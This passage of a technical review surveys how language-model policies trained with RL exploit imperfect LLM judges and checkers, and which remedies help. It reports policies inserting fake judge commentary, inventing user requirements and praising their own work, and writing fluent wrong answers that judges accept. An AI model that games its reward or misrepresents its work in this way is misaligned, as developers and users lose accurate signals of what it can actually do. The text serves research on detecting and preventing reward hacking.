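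The explanation lies in the advantage, which is an answer's reward after GRPO has adjusted it for the average and spread of its group. Take a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it. Squared distances from the average add up to 8q(1 − q). GRPO divides by the unbiased standard deviation, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) sets out, which means dividing this sum by seven before taking the root. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

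(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.72 for each accepted answer if it accepts five. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

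Rejections matter too, because a rejected answer has a negative advantage. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the average answer. Pattern A, with an acceptance rate of 61%, would score 0.98 on hard problems with q = 0.21 but −0.06 on easy ones with q = 0.64. On easy problems the policy earns more by simply answering the question. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied this average advantage by the pattern's frequency, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score no longer overrated patterns on easy problems.

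The same formula explains why the first exploited flaw may not last. As A makes up more of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches A's 61%, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often than A can become more common. In a repeat of the A and B run with a different random seed, A took hold at step 50 and B at step 70, and B had replaced A by step 300. Exposure at the start of training does not predict such replacements.

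The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But the arithmetic of GRPO implies that a policy is most at risk of learning to exploit the judge on problems it rarely solves correctly, which are also the problems where developers most want it to improve.

### Exploitation without seeding

The control runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This is weak evidence that larger projects are safe, because longer runs sample many more answers and larger policies may produce flaws outside the 14 known patterns. *Gaia2* (2026) reports exploitation of a flaw that nobody had planted. During reinforcement learning on agent tasks, an agent learned to fill its outputs with material that overwhelmed the judge. The exploitation stopped once the developers added a check on style.

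A policy can also receive false rewards without learning to seek them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on incomplete code tests with training on stricter ones. Under the incomplete tests, 8.8% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, and close to half of these acceptances were verifiably wrong. According to the study, these rewards came from selection rather than learning, since the policy was already writing such programs and the tests accepted them.

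### Biases that go with real success

A pattern that the judge wrongly rewards can also spread because it tends to appear in good answers. In the experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a chosen phrase. If the phrase was common at the start, accuracy collapsed when it was associated with wrong answers and levelled off when it was associated with right ones. Even a rare phrase could spread if it was associated with right answers, because training reinforced it along with the correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites one phrase from these experiments that reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another phrase, which the checker rewarded only half the time, did not spread.

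Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same effect on open-ended tasks (following instructions and answering health questions) with an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge looks for a chosen feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if it finds it. The features were particular words, a fixed format, good wishes to the reader, and self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

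CHERRL records the score without the bonus, so researchers can identify when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues defined the onset as the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had each passed a threshold. They also used an odds ratio to measure the association between the feature and success during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that successful answers contained the feature less often than failed ones. For example, if 20% of failed answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of successful ones did.

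| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy began exploiting a feature earlier the more strongly that feature correlated with success. The order was the same with smaller and larger bonuses. Six runs with one policy are too few to rule out other explanations, such as some features being more common from the start.

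No exploitation appeared in the other two settings, good wishes in the instruction task and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely in those tasks. This would fit the exposure account, since a bonus that the judge always gives for a feature has no effect if the policy never produces that feature.

Exploitation usually grew fast once it had begun. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Even when asked for this format directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

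The harm also varied. Training without a bonus raised the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, but with the bonuses for particular words and good wishes, it ended slightly above 42.8. Automated graders assigned these scores, so the scores may not reflect errors that the graders share.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of exploitation without seeing the score that excludes the bonus. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because shortcuts are easiest to spot by comparing early and late answers.

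### Whether a stronger judge helps

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check maths answers with the model it was made from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 98% against 93%, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more likely to accept some of the empty patterns. A much larger judge, with 35 billion parameters, accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns, but accepted that one on 85% of problems. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer.

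Other evidence favours more capable judges. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that four large models monitoring for reward hacking had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it.

A judge's strength relative to the policy might matter more than its strength alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write that reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and did not see the correct answers. The policy was slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems at first, but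 soon became better.

The policy exploited the judge even though nobody had seeded any flaws. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of answers contained fake commentary from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. The cause could equally be the wider gap between the policy and the judge or the judge's own lower quality, because weakening the judge while keeping the same policy changes both.

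To fix this, they had the same model also play a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key, and accuracy no longer declined after the peak. The critic needed a word limit, because in earlier trials it won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Showing the judge two solutions side by side worked worse than showing it one, which fits the evidence from Tripathi and colleagues that judges are easier to sway in direct comparisons.

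### Twelve pairs of judge and policy

Separating the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap requires judge-policy pairs with similar gaps but different judges. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. He used eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, for a total of 12 pairs. The judges saw no reference answers and replied only yes or no, and the reward was based on how strongly they favoured yes.

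In all 11 policy-judge pairs for which Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted more answers after training, but true accuracy did not detectably improve. No pair's average accuracy gain on 200 new problems exceeded 4 percentage points at any check, which is about the sampling error. With the 0.5B policy and a 3B Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1B OLMo judge, the same policy's accuracy fell to 2%.

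Wang trained both policies on the answer key to check whether their accuracy had stayed flat only because they were too small to learn much in 150 steps. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so the results do not show that a perfect judge would have done any better.

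The policy exploited this judge without any seeding, because the errors were ordinary wrong solutions written fluently. One accepted answer set out every step correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. At the start, about 76% of the 0.5B policy's training answers were wrong, and the 3B judge accepted 27% of those wrong answers at the threshold Wang used. About a fifth of all answers were thus both wrong and accepted from the first step, whereas the patterns of Lyu and colleagues could take hold from less than 1%. The comparison is loose, since Wang's fifth covers many different mistakes, but it may explain why the policy began fooling this judge in fewer than 20 steps.

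Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the false-acceptance rate divided by the largest rise possible. For example, a rate that goes from 27% to 86% has risen 59 of a possible 73 points, which is a depth of 0.81. Onset was the step at which depth reached 0.3, and the plateau was the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

The capability gap compares the policy's accuracy with the judge's AUC at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Both are converted to log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), and the gap is the judge's value minus the policy's. An AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33 give a gap of 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. If the gap determines how soon the policy exploits the judge, a larger gap should delay exploitation, or at least not hasten it. In both of the comparisons Wang had chosen in advance, exploitation came sooner when the gap was larger.

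| Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B, Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B, Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

Across all 12 pairs, the plateau's rank correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply.

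### What twelve pairs cannot settle

These results favour the judge's own quality as the explanation, at least for how deep exploitation goes, but they do not rule out the gap. For each policy, the gap is a transformed version of the judge's AUC minus a constant, and Wang used only two policies, so the two explanations predict nearly the same results over most of the data. For both onset and plateau, the interval for the difference between the two correlations reached zero. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The 12 pairs also share judges and policies, so they are not independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals suggest.

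A judge's robustness depends on more than its AUC. With the 0.5B policy, the 3B Qwen judge and an 8B Llama judge had AUCs of 0.844 and 0.842, but plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. Some of the wrong answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge, so the two families share some weaknesses.

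Wang's data include almost no examples of the case that matters most to Kenton and colleagues, a judge clearly weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, but it came from a newer model family and was about as able, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. The policy exploited it about as fast as it exploited a judge of its own size, and both plateaus were too close to the maximum to show a difference. A cleaner test would use one fixed judge and train policies ranging from much less able than the judge to much more able.

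The length of training also limits what these results show, because a judge that looks robust at step 150 may just take longer to fail. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and with one Llama judge the measure was still rising after the window that defined the plateau. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the debate experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training process prevents it.

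## When the judge accepts wrong answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy is rewarded for being wrong. Judges without a reference answer are especially prone to this error, because a wrong answer can look much like a right one. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than one might expect, but having the judge solve the problem itself helps a great deal if it is able to solve it.

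### Plausibility in place of correctness

A reference-free judge can be sure that an answer is wrong only by doing the task itself or finding the faulty step. Noticing that an answer is fluent, orderly and definite takes far less work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge therefore scores a finished answer on how plausible it is, which is only loosely related to whether it is correct.

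Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured the effect of plausible text separately from the answer. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the accompanying explanation. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
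|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more lenient but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let z(x) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share x of the distribution below it. Discrimination is z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected), and strictness is half the sum of the two. Calculated from the averages in the table, strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84 when a plain justification is added, while discrimination rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and found that strictness clearly fell on average, while discrimination did not clearly change. Because the judges also accepted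 more right answers, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a team that tracks only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges had become more lenient.

An explanation had to support the particular answer to make the judges more lenient. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Adding persuasive rhetoric to a plain justification had no further effect. Against the trend, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when these came with explanations.

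### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy and p the share of its answers that the judge passes. Write FPR for the false-acceptance rate and FNR for the false-rejection rate. The judge passes a share 1 − FNR of the right answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

p = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)·FPR.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

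p − a = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR.

Before training, one of Zhou's policies had an accuracy of 0.209, and its judge had a false-acceptance rate of 0.651 and a false-rejection rate of 0.036. Wrong answers that the judge accepted therefore made up 0.791 × 0.651, or 0.515, of all answers, and correct answers that it rejected made up 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.008. The difference, 0.507, is the amount by which the pass rate exceeded accuracy, which gives a pass rate of 0.716.

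A judge's pass rate can match the true accuracy even when the judge is unreliable, because wrongly accepted answers can offset wrongly rejected ones. If half the answers are right, and the judge rejects 30% of the right answers and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the pass rate is 50%, the same as the accuracy.

Since FPR is at most 1 and FNR at least 0, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. If p and a are measured at the same time, this only restates that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. It becomes a testable prediction when a is the accuracy before training, because it then assumes that training will not make the policy worse. The bound is mainly useful for showing how large false progress can be, which is up to 80 points at 20% accuracy and 10 points at 90%. In Haosen Wang's run with the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the gap rose from 24 points to 66,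 with a ceiling of 75.

The product (1 − a)·FPR, measured before training, can serve as a rough warning. It is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts. In Zhou's experiments, the higher this share was in a setting, the more the judge later overstated accuracy.

### Self-play on grade-school maths

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using only the models' own verdicts on their answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. The main runs had two rounds and three random seeds.

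A hidden check measured accuracy by comparing each final answer with the answer key, which neither the judge nor the training process had access to. Across all 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's accuracy stayed near 0.20. With five rounds instead of two, the pass rate held at around 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly improve.

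The wrong answers became more convincing during training. Zhou tested this with a frozen copy of the original judge, because the judge was the same model as the policy and might have become more lenient as it trained. The frozen judge's false-acceptance rate was 0.65 on wrong answers from before training and 0.89 on those from after. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training had a clean structure and faulty arithmetic, and were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before.

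A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. In that run, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 0.03. The false progress therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

The result does not appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the procedure with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 for three of five seeds but did not rise for the other two. Accuracy hardly changed for any seed. A Llama policy showed a weaker effect, probably because its judge accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at the start.

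### Low accuracy was part of the design

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by restricting the policy to a short structured answer, with its reasoning mode off, on problems the same model solves 93% of the time when it can work them out. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. There was much less room for a gap between the judge's score and true accuracy with reasoning on, or on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions.

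| Setting | Accuracy before | Wrong answers accepted after | Gap after self-play (points) | Ceiling on gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 90.6% | 73.5 | 79.1 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 93.0% | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| 4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 54.0% | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | not reported | −4.1 | 10.7 |

The 74-point gap therefore can't be used to predict the gap for a capable model on easy problems. But in the third row the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. The same judge would do more harm on harder questions, where the model would get more answers wrong.

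Accuracy can also be low without any suppression. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning switched on, write programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. About 30% of the programs passed the hidden tests, and the model accepted 45% of the failing ones when it judged its own work. Best-of-n selection increased the overstatement from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.59 with 16 to choose from, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

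### Why a panel of judges shares the weakness

One remedy is to use several judges and accept an answer only if all of them accept it. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. For example, three such judges that each accept half of all wrong answers would together accept only one wrong answer in eight.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and that each judge accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the clumsy ones. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall. But all three accept 0.9³, or 73%, of the plausible ones and almost none of the clumsy ones. The panel therefore accepts 36.5% of wrong answers, instead of the 12.5% it would accept if the judges' errors were independent. Training then favours plausible answers, and once the policy writes no clumsy ones, the panel accepts 73% of its wrong answers. Under a majority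 vote, the share rises from 50% to 97%.

Zhou proves that if all the judges on a panel respond to the same signal of plausibility, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-acceptance rate. This holds for any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never changes an acceptance to a rejection. The proof assumes the shared signal, and whether real judges have one is an empirical question.

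In Zhou's experiment, the self-play policy's wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used to train it. The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

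The strict panel was barely better than Llama alone, and it also rejected about 36% of the right answers. The table shows the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers on average. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not help. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and they jointly accepted 73% of its wrong answers. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

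Researchers had seen a similar limit with ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores are combined. In 2023 Coste and colleagues argued, from experiments with synthetic labels, that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences instead and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. This may be partly because ensemble members often start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning. Their disagreement then reflects the limited preference data but not the errors they share from pretraining.

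More recent work has measured how much independent information a panel contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold standard was the majority view of 100 people per item. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth roughly

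k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2. The formula levels off at 1/φ, which means that no number of further judges with the same correlation would be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even with access to the correct labels, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. A panel can still be useful to a team that does not know which judge is best, since the average member was right on only about 67.5% of items in the first dataset. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on those it is less clear that a judge outvoted by the majority has made an error.

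*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors. Changing the type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models correlate with those of specialised decision models, which are cheaper and faster.

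### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiments was commit-first judging, in which the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's and accepts only if the two match. Telling the judge only to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain left the false-acceptance rate at 0.719. Commit-first judging reduced it to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. These figures come from a sample of 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so 0.012 represents roughly one accepted wrong answer. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer also had a false-acceptance rate of about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of right answers.

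The method works because the policy's writing no longer affects the verdict. If the judge solves the problem independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it reaches the same wrong answer. Its false-acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%. The actual rate is usually much lower, because two wrong answers are seldom the same. If the judge's wrong answer matched the policy's one time in six, the rate would be 1.2%.

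Zhou attributes the improvement to removing anchoring, the influence of a visible answer on the judge's own thinking. More computation may also have contributed. The standard judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), whereas in the Gemma experiments the judge that solved the problem first had its reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048. The recompute instruction also asked for a solution, but a judge may not follow such an instruction fully. Allowing both kinds of judge the same amount of computation would help to separate the two causes.

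When Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

Commit-first judging needs a judge that can solve the task, because the judge in effect writes its own answer key. In the programming experiment, committing reduced the gap after best-of-16 selection from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one, so a considerable gap remained even with capable judges.

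This limits the method at the frontier, where a policy may attempt problems that no available judge can solve. Cai and colleagues found that solving first gave their judges only limited and inconsistent protection, possibly because the judges themselves answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. A policy could also, in principle, learn to imitate its judge's mistakes. This did not happen in Zhou's two rounds of training, but it might with longer training.

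### Judges that agree on a test but differ in training

Commit-first judging also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which essays and advice don't have. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such open-ended tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation). They then used the Qwen3 judges to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

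They measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's eventual score from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High |
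| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Every judge eventually gave high scores to the policies trained against it, but a judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict how the gold judge would score those policies. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did, yet the policies trained against it scored far higher with the gold judge. The agreement test did not cover the very different answers that each policy moved to.

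The successful policies had learned to surround their outputs with invented rules or requirements that the outputs appeared to satisfy, and to add favourable assessments of their own work, rather than to write better answers. One output received the top score of 9 even though it was a refusal to write an ordinary essay. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the policies and found the same strategy throughout. The strategy still worked after warnings about it were added to the gold judge's instructions.

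The outputs also received undeserved high scores from a second judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with a baseline model's on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder technical questions, close to OpenAI's much more capable o3 on both. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower, so the effect depends on the starting model. This particular strategy may also fail on newer judges.

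Under Arena-Hard's instructions for technical questions, the judge must write its own answer before assessing the others. In a judgement that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4.1 instead copied the policy's program, in the format that the policy had falsely presented as the user's preference. The instruction therefore does not guarantee an independent answer. It would be safer to have the judge write its answer before it sees the policy's.

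The gold scores may have been high because distillation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. If so, the policy with the highest gold score was the one that best exploited the gold judge. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark. A second language model is a weak safeguard because judges' errors correlate strongly, and in this case both it and the gold judge came from OpenAI. Reading even a few dozen outputs would have exposed the problem.

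### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

An exact answer key prevents the judge from accepting wrong final answers, but it still accepts a right answer that the policy guessed or reached through an invalid step. Commit-first judging has the same limitation because it compares only final answers. If true quality includes sound reasoning, accepting these right answers is also a false acceptance.

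*FAPO* (flawed-aware policy optimisation; Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in three models, between 20% and 40% of solutions with correct answers to competition-style maths problems contained faulty reasoning, according to a Qwen3-32B judge. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key improved its accuracy, but the share of flawed solutions among its correct answers stayed at about 30%.

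Rewarding flawed solutions seems to help early in training and do harm later. At first the policy produces few fully correct solutions, and the reward at least moves it towards right answers. Later, the same reward reinforces guesswork when the policy could reason properly. In a trial where Ding and colleagues treated flawed solutions as wrong from the start, the policy improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

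Their method makes the change gradually. A fully correct solution gets a reward of 1, a right answer with faulty reasoning gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the effect of a zero depends on the other answers. In a group with one fully correct solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the flawed solutions. If the group instead has five fully correct solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5, so training discourages the flawed solutions. Training starts to discourage them once fully correct solutions outnumber wrong answers.

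Policies trained with this reward did better than those trained with the answer key alone at almost every check on two maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They also produced fewer flawed solutions, and training took less than 20% longer. The evidence on reasoning quality depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-32B, which both labelled the data for the small judge that detected flaws during training and measured the results, though Ding and colleagues also checked some solutions by hand.

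Judging the reasoning also gives a policy something new to exploit. Ding and colleagues tried a more detailed reward based on the share of steps completed correctly before the first error. The policy learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, and its progress stalled after a good start.

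## When the judge rejects right answers

Raising the score an answer needs to pass makes a lenient judge accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. These false rejections never reward a policy for being wrong, and random ones mostly just slow training. But if they fall mainly on one kind of question, a policy can learn to stop answering questions of that kind.

### Sources of false rejections

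Even a checker with an answer key rejects some right answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers to maths problems and wrongly accepted none. One rejected answer was 0.028672, which equals the fraction in the key, 448/15625. A language model judging answers to the same set of problems wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

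*TinyV* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers most often reject right answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation. It adds a small model to recheck the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi put the improvement at 2.6 to 2.8 points, but note that the small model's false-acceptance rate is unreported.

Reference-free judges can make most of their false rejections on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which such a judge rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

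### How much random error training tolerates

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the difference between the two drives learning:

J = 1 − FNR − FPR.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a simplified model to predict that this kind of noise mainly slows learning while J is positive. In the model, the policy learns nothing at J = 0 and gets worse when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same boundary.

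A judge that misjudges 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.2. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

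Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and inverted the test results for some groups of answers. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At the tested rates up to 20%, the score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without noise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

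Inverting the results of individual answers did more harm than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, though with only two noisy runs. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all eight answers to a question fail, inverting the whole group's results leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from them, but inverting one result gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.47.

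Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a question came up in training, so their results do not cover errors that a judge repeats. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found clear harm from noise, and five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data. Gupta and Joshi explain the apparent conflict by the type of noise. The wrong labels in the 2026 paper were the model's own wrong answers, so the reward favoured the same mistake every time. The average drop in score across five maths benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

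A policy can work around repeated false rejections if it can find another form of answer that passes. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a checker rejected every right answer written in English. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo policy learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both still learned the task, but late. If a checker rejected every answer in a subject, the policy would get no useful signal there and could at best stop improving. The outcome can be worse if the policy also earns some reward for declining to answer.

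### Paying a policy to abstain

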